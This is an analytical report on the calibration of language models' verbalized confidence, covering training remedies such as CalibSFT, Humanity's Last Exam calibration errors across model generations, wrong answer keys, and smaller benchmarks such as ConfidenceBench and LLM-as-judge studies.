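Even a good reward can only reinforce confidence levels that the model produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled stated confidences from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B before any calibration training. Each model gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than one in twenty replies, though many of its answers were wrong.

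This slows the training down. If a model writes confidence value $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the update to that value's score is proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where $u_i$ is the average reward for writing the value and $J$ is the model's current average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes "95%" in 99 cases out of 100 and "30%" in the remaining one. The honest number earns a much better reward, but the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote the two numbers equally often.

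When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues, ECE fell but discrimination didn't improve during training. The model's stated confidence moved between a few high values, without getting better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

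Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer receives a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model gets 30 of the 50 right, the right answers get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. Averaged over all 50 answers, the targets equal the success rate of 60%. The team then selects equal numbers of answers at each target level, so that the model trains on the whole range. It trains on the target confidence for all the selected answers, but on the reasoning only for the right ones.

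Adding this preparation before training with the Brier reward lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight general reasoning tests. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both groups. CalibSFT also lowered average ECE on both groups for four other calibration rewards, and none of them lost accuracy on average. Without reinforcement learning, CalibSFT reduced ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.142 but lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. The method adds work to training because it requires generating and checking 50 answers per question.

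### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also choose their training with benchmark scores in mind. Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this helps to keep models guessing. A developer who wants to lead the rankings will prefer a model that always guesses to an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. Adding a few special tests for false answers won't help much if all the prominent benchmarks still reward guessing.

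They propose changing the main benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers, much like the rule in the SimpleQA paper, and to state in the instructions how confident the model should be before it answers.

The argument explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they write "95%" beside a guess. Ordinary benchmarks don't score the percentage, so a model could answer every question, label its guesses "30%", and get the same score as one that claims to be certain. The experiments with the Brier reward suggest that developers could train models to give calibrated percentages with little or no loss of accuracy. But benchmarks give developers no credit for this, and a company competing for first place may not want to give up even 0.9 points.

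### Model size and developers' choices

The reward calculation does not depend on the size of the model. A more capable model might face more questions where the odds are 90 to 10 and fewer where they are 60 to 40, so it would be wrong less often when it claimed certainty. But a correctness-only reward would still push it towards certainty in both cases, so there is no reason to expect the calibration penalty to disappear merely because models improve.

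The penalty depends on how developers train a base model into a chat model. Xiao and colleagues report that Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B had decent calibration in their tests. The Tulu version, which the Allen Institute for AI trained using DPO, was much worse, with an ECE of 0.195, so the researchers chose that one to repair. Both versions started from the same base model, so the difference must have arisen after pretraining.

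Post-training also seems to preserve much of the information a model needs to state its confidence accurately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that a linear readout of the base Qwen2.5 7B model's internal state predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The model's stated confidence followed an almost unrelated direction in that state. Miao and Ungar could also raise and lower the stated confidence of chat-tuned models using directions taken from the base versions, which suggests that chat training had preserved this part of the mechanism for stating confidence.

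A developer could therefore probably remove much of the penalty, but none of the remedies described here has results for models above 8 billion parameters. Most of the experiments also used short questions with answers that a program can check. It is uncertain how well the remedies would work on a leading model handling open-ended requests, where answers are hard to score as right or wrong. In the experiments with the Brier reward, calibration error on unfamiliar tasks remained around 0.2, even with CalibSFT.

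No leading developer appears to have announced training its released chat models with this kind of calibration reward. The Amazon researchers worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and did not report using their methods in Amazon's own. A developer could be using such a reward privately, but the 29 model reports that Hu and colleagues searched contain no calibration figures that would show it.

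## Stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can't measure the calibration penalty of leading closed models, but they can ask the released chat versions how confident they are and check the answers. The longest public series of these measurements on one test comes from Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released in January 2025. Scale has since published a calibration error for nearly every model on its leaderboard, from GPT-4o to the top models of November 2026. The errors have fallen substantially, but on average by about as much as they would have if accuracy had risen and confidence had stayed the same.

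### The exam and its confidence prompt

The exam has 2,500 questions, about 41% of them in mathematics and the rest spread over the sciences, engineering and the humanities. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in hummingbirds supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the others need a short exact answer. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote the questions, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. The exam's paper later appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

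Under Scale's prompt, adapted from SimpleQA, the model writes an explanation, then an exact answer, then a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another model, o3-mini, extracts the answer and compares it with the key. The confidence therefore refers to an answer the model has just written in its own turn, the condition in which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found chat-tuned models most overconfident.

Scale reports RMS calibration error from 0 to 100, so an error of 34 is 0.34 in the units of the earlier sections. The scoring code sorts the answers by confidence and puts about 100 in each bin. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated model could have an error of up to about 5 by chance. Other benchmarks also use this measure. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of automated proving in theoretical computer science, uses the same code with a bin setting of 40 for its 398 problems.

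### Errors from GPT-4o onwards

The table lists the main named models in order of release, then the two highest-scoring entries on the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues and Scale had online in November 2026. The last column adds accuracy and error, which gives the highest mean confidence consistent with those two figures, as explained below.

| Model | Released | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Accuracy + error |
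|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 4.1% | 84 | 88 |
| o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| o3 | 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 11.5% | 71 | 83 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
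| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Top entry, November 2026 | | 54.8% | 39 | 94 |
| Second entry, November 2026 | | 46.5% | 20 | 67 |

Calibration error has not fallen steadily. Among named models, o3 had the lowest error in April 2025, but the figure rose again to 50 with GPT-5 four months later. Differences of a point or two mean little. Phan and colleagues' leaderboard listed Gemini 3.1 Pro with 45.9% accuracy and an error of 50 in February 2026, and with 46.4% and 51 by May.

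Two of the 55 entries in the series lack a calibration error figure. One of them is Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, which Scale had just added in November 2026 with an accuracy of 46.1%.

### How much of the fall comes from better accuracy

RMS error and the confidence gap are closely related. If $g_b$ is mean confidence minus accuracy in bin $b$, then

$$\text{RMS}^2 = \text{Gap}^2 + \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left(g_b - \text{Gap}\right)^2$$

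The last term measures how much the gap varies between bins. It can't be negative, so the RMS error is at least the size of the overall gap. Mean confidence can therefore exceed accuracy by at most the RMS error, which is why the sum in the table is an upper limit.

A model that always stated 93% confidence, o1's average, would have a calibration error of 85 at 8% accuracy and 38 at 54.8% accuracy. The top entry of November 2026 has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. That error is less than half of o1's, but the drop could have come entirely from higher accuracy, with no gain in self-knowledge.

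The same holds for the leaderboard as a whole. The next table groups the 53 entries that have a calibration error by their accuracy. (The sums come from unrounded figures.)

| Accuracy | Entries | Mean accuracy | Mean error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 | 78.9 |
| Above 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 | 85.7 |

From the weakest group to the strongest, mean accuracy rises by about 35 points and mean error falls by about the same amount. The middle group does somewhat better than this pattern, mainly because of a few entries like o3.

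Higher accuracy explains more of the fall in calibration error for some developers than for others. Google's error fell by 21 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but accuracy rose by 25, which more than accounts for the improvement. Anthropic's error fell by 37 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.7, while accuracy rose by 32. OpenAI had the largest fall that accuracy can't explain. Its error fell by 33 points from o1 to GPT-5 while accuracy rose by only 17, so GPT-5 must have stated lower confidence. From GPT-5 Pro (31.6% accuracy, error 49) to GPT-5.4 Pro, however, the error fell by 11 points and accuracy rose by 13, so higher accuracy again accounts for the whole improvement.

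The recent record looks even worse when only the leading models are compared. GPT-5 was first on Phan and colleagues' list in August 2025. By November 2026, the top accuracy had more than doubled, but the leader's calibration error was only 11 points lower. If GPT-5's mean confidence was at most 75% and the new leader's is near its upper limit of 94%, the leading model's confidence has risen by about the difference between the gain in accuracy and the fall in calibration error.

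Later models may still know more about their own mistakes than earlier ones did. The sum is only an upper limit, and a single error figure does not measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model whose accuracy rose with its confidence would also have an error of 39 if it were 39 points too confident in every bin. To tell that model from one that always writes 94%, Scale would have to publish mean confidence or AUROC alongside the error.

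The second entry has an error of 20 at 46.5% accuracy, so the model's mean confidence was at most 66.5%. Constant confidence of 93% would have given an error of about 46. This is a real change in stated confidence, and no other named model in the table with accuracy above 30% has an error nearly as low. But stating 66.5% after every answer would also give an error of 20, so the figure shows lower confidence, not necessarily a better ability to tell which answers are right.

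### Scale's study of o3 and o4-mini

Scale had already encountered this problem in April 2025, when o3 and o4-mini came out with much lower calibration errors than earlier models. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the stated confidences used to calculate those errors. They also calculated a baseline by keeping each model's answers and replacing every stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100.

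| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Error | Error with random confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

Three of the four models did far worse than random numbers. The fourth, o3, did about as well as random numbers, and the two-point difference was not significant. o1's stated confidence was high on most questions, while o3's was spread almost evenly over the whole scale.

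Han and colleagues checked whether o3 gave its higher numbers to answers that were more often right, which would make that spread valuable. They sorted the answers into ten confidence bins from 0% to 100%, plotted the accuracy in each, and saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy. They explain the lower calibration error by noting that models get most of the exam wrong, so any model that states lower confidence on average will have a lower calibration error, regardless of which answers get the lower numbers.

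The published figures are not entirely consistent. o1's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by 93 − 8 = 85 points, and an RMS error can't be smaller than that gap, but Scale reports 83. The code would give 83 if it left out the 100 most confident of the 2,500 answers. The discrepancy is larger for o3, whose error would be about 45 if its confidences were spread evenly and unrelated to accuracy. Either the reported 34 is too low, or o3's accuracy rose with its confidence more than the plot suggests. The leaderboard's errors may therefore be several points too low, especially for models whose confidences span the whole scale. But even if the second entry's true error were 30 instead of 20, its mean confidence could be no higher than 76.5%.

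The random baseline is also useful for judging the later entries. For a model with accuracy $a$, random confidences have an expected error of about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + (0.5 - a)^2}$$

This comes to 41 at o3's accuracy, slightly above the 36 that Scale reports, and to 29 for both of the top two entries of November 2026. The top entry's reported error is 39, which is worse than random numbers would give, while the second entry's is 20. Only three of the 53 entries have a lower error than the formula gives: the second entry, o3, and one more with an accuracy of 19.2%. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and both Claude Opus models from 2026 would all have had a lower calibration error if Scale had replaced their stated confidences with random numbers.

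Comparing the models with this baseline is a little unfair to them, because random confidence values average 50% and the leading models answer about half the questions on this test correctly. Random values would do badly on an easy test.

### The same models on easy problems

Han and colleagues ran such a test to see whether o3 was simply less confident about everything. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which all four models score about 96% or 97%. The last two columns of the table compare these results with those from the exam.

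| Model | Accuracy on GSM8K | Mean confidence | Error | Drop in accuracy on the exam | Drop in confidence on the exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 | 88 points | 7 points |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4 | 83 points | 4 points |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3 | 79 points | 22 points |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 | 76 points | 29 points |

On these problems o3 was underconfident. Its error of 24 is about twice its gap of 13 points, because it gave low confidence to a few scattered problems and got nearly all of those right. Han and colleagues inspected the replies and found no obvious reason for the low confidence.

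They then changed the prompt to ask for an explanation of the confidence score as well as of the answer. Although o3 still didn't explain its confidence, the change eliminated its confidences of 50% and below, raised its mean confidence to 90% and cut its calibration error from 24 to 9. Its accuracy hardly changed. Some of the differences between models on the leaderboard could therefore depend on how each one reacts to a single fixed prompt.

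The difference in confidence between the two tests is better evidence of progress than the fall in error on the exam. o1's mean confidence was only 7 points lower on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam than on the very easy ones of GSM8K. The difference was 29 points for o3 and 22 for o4-mini. The two newer models responded to difficulty several times as strongly, though their confidence still fell far less than their accuracy, as the hard-easy effect would predict. The result for o4-mini is particularly convincing because the model was nearly certain on GSM8K, where it was nearly always right, so its lower confidence on the exam didn't come from general underconfidence.

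So by April 2025 some reasoning models stated lower confidence on a hard test than on an easy one, though o3's stated confidence seemed to do little to separate its right answers from its wrong ones on hard questions. Han and colleagues add that sampling a model's answers repeatedly might measure its confidence better than asking for it. But repeating every question 100 times, as OpenAI did on SimpleQA, would be far too expensive on a test that requires so much reasoning. They also suggest testing questions of intermediate difficulty.

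### Questions that earlier models got wrong

The first errors in the series resulted partly from how the organisers chose the questions. People submitted more than 70,000, and the organisers tested them on several leading models of the time. A question with an exact answer passed only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 questions passed. The University of Sydney (2026) notes that this filter explains why GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored so low at first.

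As with SimpleQA, such a filter makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. The effect is stronger here because the organisers discarded every exact-answer question that the screening models got right. If one of those models was perfectly calibrated and later repeated its answers on the finished exam, every exact answer it gave with 60% confidence would be wrong, a gap of 60 points between confidence and accuracy.

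The exam's questions were selected using older models' mistakes, so the selection lowers later models' accuracy less, or not at all. A later model would therefore have a lower calibration error even if it were no better calibrated than the older models on ordinary questions. Part of the fall from the high eighties comes from this difference. The sum of accuracy and calibration error is less affected, because it is an upper limit on average stated confidence and the selection mainly affects accuracy.

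Scale made one more change in April 2025, when it finalised the exam. It removed known errors and questions that models could easily answer with a web search, and replaced some of the removed questions with others from a reserve. According to Phan and colleagues, results on the final version were similar to those on the earlier one, so this change shouldn't affect the series much.

### Wrong answers in the key

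Another problem is that some of the exam's official answers are wrong, which puts the newer models at a disadvantage. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is scored as confidently wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding.

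If a model answers a share $a$ of the questions correctly and a share $r$ of the answer keys is wrong, its measured accuracy is roughly $a(1-r)$, so the wrong keys add about $a \times r$ to its apparent overconfidence. With 15% of keys wrong, measured accuracy falls by less than one point for a model that gets 5% of the questions right, and by nine points for one that gets 60% right. Wrong keys therefore had little effect on the 2024 results, but they could now account for a good part of a leading model's calibration error.

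Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *HLE-Verified*. Experts working with the Alibaba team checked the whole exam, confirming 668 questions as they stood, correcting 1,143, and leaving 689 as uncertain. The team then tested seven models on the text-only questions with and without the corrections.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56 → 49 |
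| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40 → 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45 → 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55 → 46 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56 → 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73 → 63 |

Every model's calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points, about as much as accuracy rose, while mean confidence over the full set barely changed. On the questions where the experts had changed the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28 and its accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. Much of its apparent overconfidence on those questions was due to faults in the original questions and answers.

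The corrections might slightly favor the models. Zhai and colleagues used repeated answers from leading models to help find suspicious questions, so an answer key that differed from the models' answers was more likely to be flagged than a wrong key that matched them. But human experts made the final decisions, and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

Even after the corrections, all seven models were far too confident. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest calibration error, 32, while Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 49 although it answered nearly half the questions correctly. By the random-confidence formula, a model with Gemini's corrected accuracy would have an error of 29. Wrong answer keys partly explain why the errors have stayed high, but most of the overconfidence remains after the corrections.

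### Calibration error as a safety score

The Center for AI Safety includes the exam's calibration error in its Risk Index, which averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the test as "Humanity's Last Exam - Miscalibration". The other tests cover matters such as jailbreaks, help with dangerous biology and giving false answers under pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest average at the time, 33.6, and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth.

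It is reasonable to include overconfidence in a safety index, because people may act on a wrong answer if the model sounds certain. But calibration error on this exam also falls as a model becomes more capable. If the index uses the raw error, a model that gains 30 points of accuracy without changing its confidence lowers its error by 30 points and its overall risk score by 5, so it would look safer simply because it knows more.

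On the original text-only questions, Zhai and colleagues measured nearly the same calibration error for the two models in the newsletter, 55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini's accuracy was 10 points higher, so its mean confidence could have been as high as 96%, compared with at most 85% for Claude. A user would probably have seen Gemini express more confidence on the questions it got wrong. Publishing the average confidence on wrong answers would show this more directly.

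Scale also treats calibration errors above 80 with accuracy below 10% as strong evidence of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error doesn't measure this. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence hallucinates every time, yet its calibration error is zero. If its answers were all right and it still stated 0%, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible error. These are extreme cases, and a chatbot that writes "93%" beside a wrong answer is certainly misleading its user, but calibration error measures the stated percentage and not whether the model should have answered.

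### New versions of the exam

The Center for AI Safety has continued to correct a separate version called HLE-Rolling, and released a new edition on 17 September 2026. The Center acted on outside feedback and replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. Correcting answer keys tends to lower calibration error, while adding hard questions tends to raise it, so calibration errors on HLE-Rolling are not directly comparable with those on the original exam. HLE-Rolling is meant to give researchers a benchmark to use once faulty questions, rather than the models' abilities, limit scores on the original.

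HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, was released five days later and is already displacing the original exam. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the testing company Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, lists HLE-Diamond among its current tests and the original among its legacy ones. The published HLE-Diamond results give only accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.2%, GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon at 71.3%.

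Calibration figures for these models would be useful, but RMS error alone would be even harder to interpret than before, because a model with 80.2% accuracy could claim 100% certainty on every answer and still have an error of only about 20. The lowest error on Scale's leaderboard is also about 20, but that model had to keep its average confidence to about two thirds to achieve it.

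## Independent tests comparing older and newer models

Humanity's Last Exam reports only accuracy and calibration error for each model, which makes it hard to tell better calibration from better answers. Some smaller tests report more detail. Two of them, both from 2026, tested successive models from the same developer on the same questions, with different results. In one, which used multiple-choice questions, newer models were usually much better calibrated than the ones they replaced. In the other, where models judged whether a text was faithful to its source, newer models were no better calibrated on average.

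### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026 ffrench-Constant and colleagues released ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 questions with four options each. One of the researchers wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- Spatial questions, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
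- Calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong answer.
- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a certain chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

Fifteen models answered every question three times and gave a percentage with each answer. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

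The table covers the product lines that have more than one generation, plus GPT-5 at its standard setting, two smaller Gemini models and the volunteer. For comparison, the last column gives $a(1-a)$, the Brier score of someone with the same accuracy $a$ who states $a$ as their confidence in every answer. Such a person is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
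|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
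| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Brier scores fell with each new model in the Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro lines. Only the oldest model in each line scored worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875.

Higher accuracy explains only part of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving the same confidence for every answer, so its percentages were of no net use. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.040 better than its own constant-confidence baseline. Successive Opus versions beat their baselines by 0.029, 0.041 and 0.079, and Sonnet went from slightly worse than its baseline to 0.069 better. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the Brier score improved by 0.038 even though accuracy fell a little.

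The ECE column helps separate gains in calibration from gains in discrimination. ECE rose slightly between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, from 0.124 to 0.141, so the lower Brier score must have come mainly from more right answers and from percentages that better separated right answers from wrong ones. ECE then halved with Opus 4.6 while accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, which makes this the test's clearest gain in calibration. The remaining miscalibration in Opus 4.6 is mostly underconfidence, on all four kinds of question.

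The evidence for Gemini Pro is weaker. Its ECE fell by 0.112 while its accuracy rose by 0.133, so an overconfident model's ECE could have fallen that much with no change in its stated confidence. Google's models showed the same pattern on Humanity's Last Exam.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, although it was one of the newest models in the test. It gave nearly all its answers a confidence near 25% or above 80%, and the high-confidence answers were often wrong. ffrench-Constant and colleagues correctly conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, but Flash-Lite's result could reflect its size more than its generation. It is a small model, and the test did not include an older Flash-Lite for comparison. In the Claude family, the larger Opus had a lower (better) Brier score than Sonnet at every release.

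### How much 200 questions can show

The Brier scores of the Claude and Gemini Pro models varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most 0.012, which is small compared with most of the improvements. But that figure measures only how much a model's answers change when it sees the same questions again, and a different set of 200 questions could change the scores more. Small differences in ECE are even less informative, because a perfectly calibrated respondent could easily score around 0.05 by chance on a test of this size. The human volunteer's ECE of 0.053 is therefore compatible with perfect calibration, and the best models' scores of just under 0.07 are roughly compatible with it too.

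The unknowable questions also have a large effect on the Brier score. Suppose a model gets 90% of the ordinary questions and 25% of the unknowable ones right, for an overall accuracy of about 74%. If it states 74% confidence on every question, its Brier score is 0.194. If it instead states 90% on ordinary questions and 25% on unknowable ones, its score falls to 0.114. That improvement of 0.079 is as large as the margin by which Opus 4.6 beat its yardstick. A model could achieve it just by recognising which questions are unknowable, without being able to tell which of its calculations went wrong.

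The better models answered far more than 25% of the unknowable questions correctly, though they typically reported 25% confidence. The volunteer got 28% right. The models may have picked up on a pattern in how the author chose the wrong options. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider such underconfidence preferable to overconfidence for most uses, but it still adds to a model's calibration error.

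Refusals complicate comparisons between developers. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models sometimes declined to quote from copyrighted books, and the team scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of all questions. Claude models almost never refused, so refusals don't affect the comparison between Claude generations.

OpenAI's models can't be compared across generations here because all of them belong to the GPT-5 family. One volunteer is also too few to represent human ability. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly lower Brier scores than this volunteer, who got 70.5% right, but the volunteer's confidence was more informative relative to accuracy, beating the yardstick by 0.103.

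### Newer models as judges of other texts

Developers and researchers often use a language model as a judge, for example to check whether a summary is faithful to its source article. A judge is more useful if its stated confidence is reliable, because people can then review only the doubtful cases. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this task in September 2026.

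The models read a source and a claim, answered whether the source fully supported the claim, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The 2,700 examples came from nine collections, 300 from each, covering news summaries, meetings, expert answers and similar material. The plain prompt defined each confidence range, such as 55 to 69 for "somewhat confident". A longer version added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both answers before deciding.

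Calibration error here is ECE computed with an equal number of judgments in each bin. It is reported as a percentage, so 8.0% corresponds to 0.080. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, plain prompt | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, longer prompt | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
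|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | 80.6% | 11.0% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 11.2% | 4.4% | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 9.7% | 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 13.5% | −2.7 |
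| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.2% | −0.3 |

With the plain prompt, average calibration error was about the same for the five older models (11.3%) and the five newer ones (11.0%). GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o (12.7% versus 8.0%), and Sonnet's error rose slightly with each version. Only Gemini improved, and it started with the highest error.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 make an unusually clean comparison because they had the same balanced accuracy, so differences in accuracy could not have lowered the newer model's error.

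However, all ten models had a balanced accuracy between 80.6% and 83.3%, a suspiciously narrow range for models released up to a year and a half apart. Some of the official labels may be disputable, since people can disagree about whether a source fully supports a claim. If so, a better model would be marked wrong on cases where its confidence was reasonable, much as wrong answer keys hurt the strongest models on Humanity's Last Exam. In Hsiao's results, this would look the same as real overconfidence.

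The longer prompt reduced every model's error, mostly because of the warning. Adding the warning alone lowered the error by an average of 4.5 points in older models and 3.6 in newer ones, while asking the models to argue both sides had almost no effect. Adding that one paragraph thus made far more difference than moving to a newer generation. With the longer prompt, the older models were slightly better calibrated on average, with an error of 6.7% against 7.9% for the newer ones.

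### What changed in mid-2025

Hsiao does find a difference between generations in how the longer prompt affected accuracy. It lowered the older models' balanced accuracy by 1.8 points on average and raised the newer models' by 0.7. The instruction to doubt their answers apparently led the older models to reverse some correct verdicts, while the newer ones could lower their confidence without changing the answer.

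A related measurement gave a similar result. Hsiao calculated how accurate each model would have been if its verdict had been based on its confidence score, using the best possible cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported". Under the longer prompt, these verdicts would have been noticeably more accurate than the ones the older models wrote. For models released after mid-2025, the difference was close to zero, which means their written verdicts agreed better with their confidence scores.

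The paper calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the older group includes GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in the first half of 2025. Mid-2025 is the more accurate dividing line.

Newer models, especially Claude and Gemini, also used more of the confidence scale under the plain prompt. On a different task, rating the quality of summaries, stated confidence agreed better with human experts in each successive GPT model, while scores based on token probabilities went up and down. Both changes make stated confidence more informative, but average confidence could still exceed accuracy by as much as before.

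The differences between neighbouring versions are small enough to call for some caution. When Hsiao repeated part of the experiment with other examples from the same collections, the estimated benefit of the longer prompt changed by up to 1.6 points. Sonnet's total rise of 1.8 points could therefore easily be noise, though the 4.7-point rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is probably too large to be.

### Agents searching through documents

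Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and five models that neither of those studies covers. All six worked as agents, meaning they could search files with software tools before answering. The 41 questions resemble a junior financial analyst's work. Answering one might require finding the version of a fund's rules that applied on a certain date, then a clause in that version, then a figure in a monthly report.

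In the clean condition, the folder held only the documents that contained the answer. In the buried condition, it also held many irrelevant ones. Each model answered every question three times per condition and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. All models except GLM-5.3 also took an easier test of reading values off charts. The table gives mean stated confidence and then accuracy, excluding the few answers without a confidence rating.

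| Model | Charts | Clean documents | Buried documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% / 97.1% | 98.5% / 82.9% | 97.7% / 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% / 97.1% | 91.8% / 89.4% | 88.2% / 80.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 91.5% / 89.4% | 88.9% / 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% / 96.1% | 92.4% / 87.0% | 85.1% / 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% / 84.3% | 99.9% / 85.2% | 93.8% / 72.8% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% / 95.1% | 95.6% / 82.9% | 94.5% / 74.0% |

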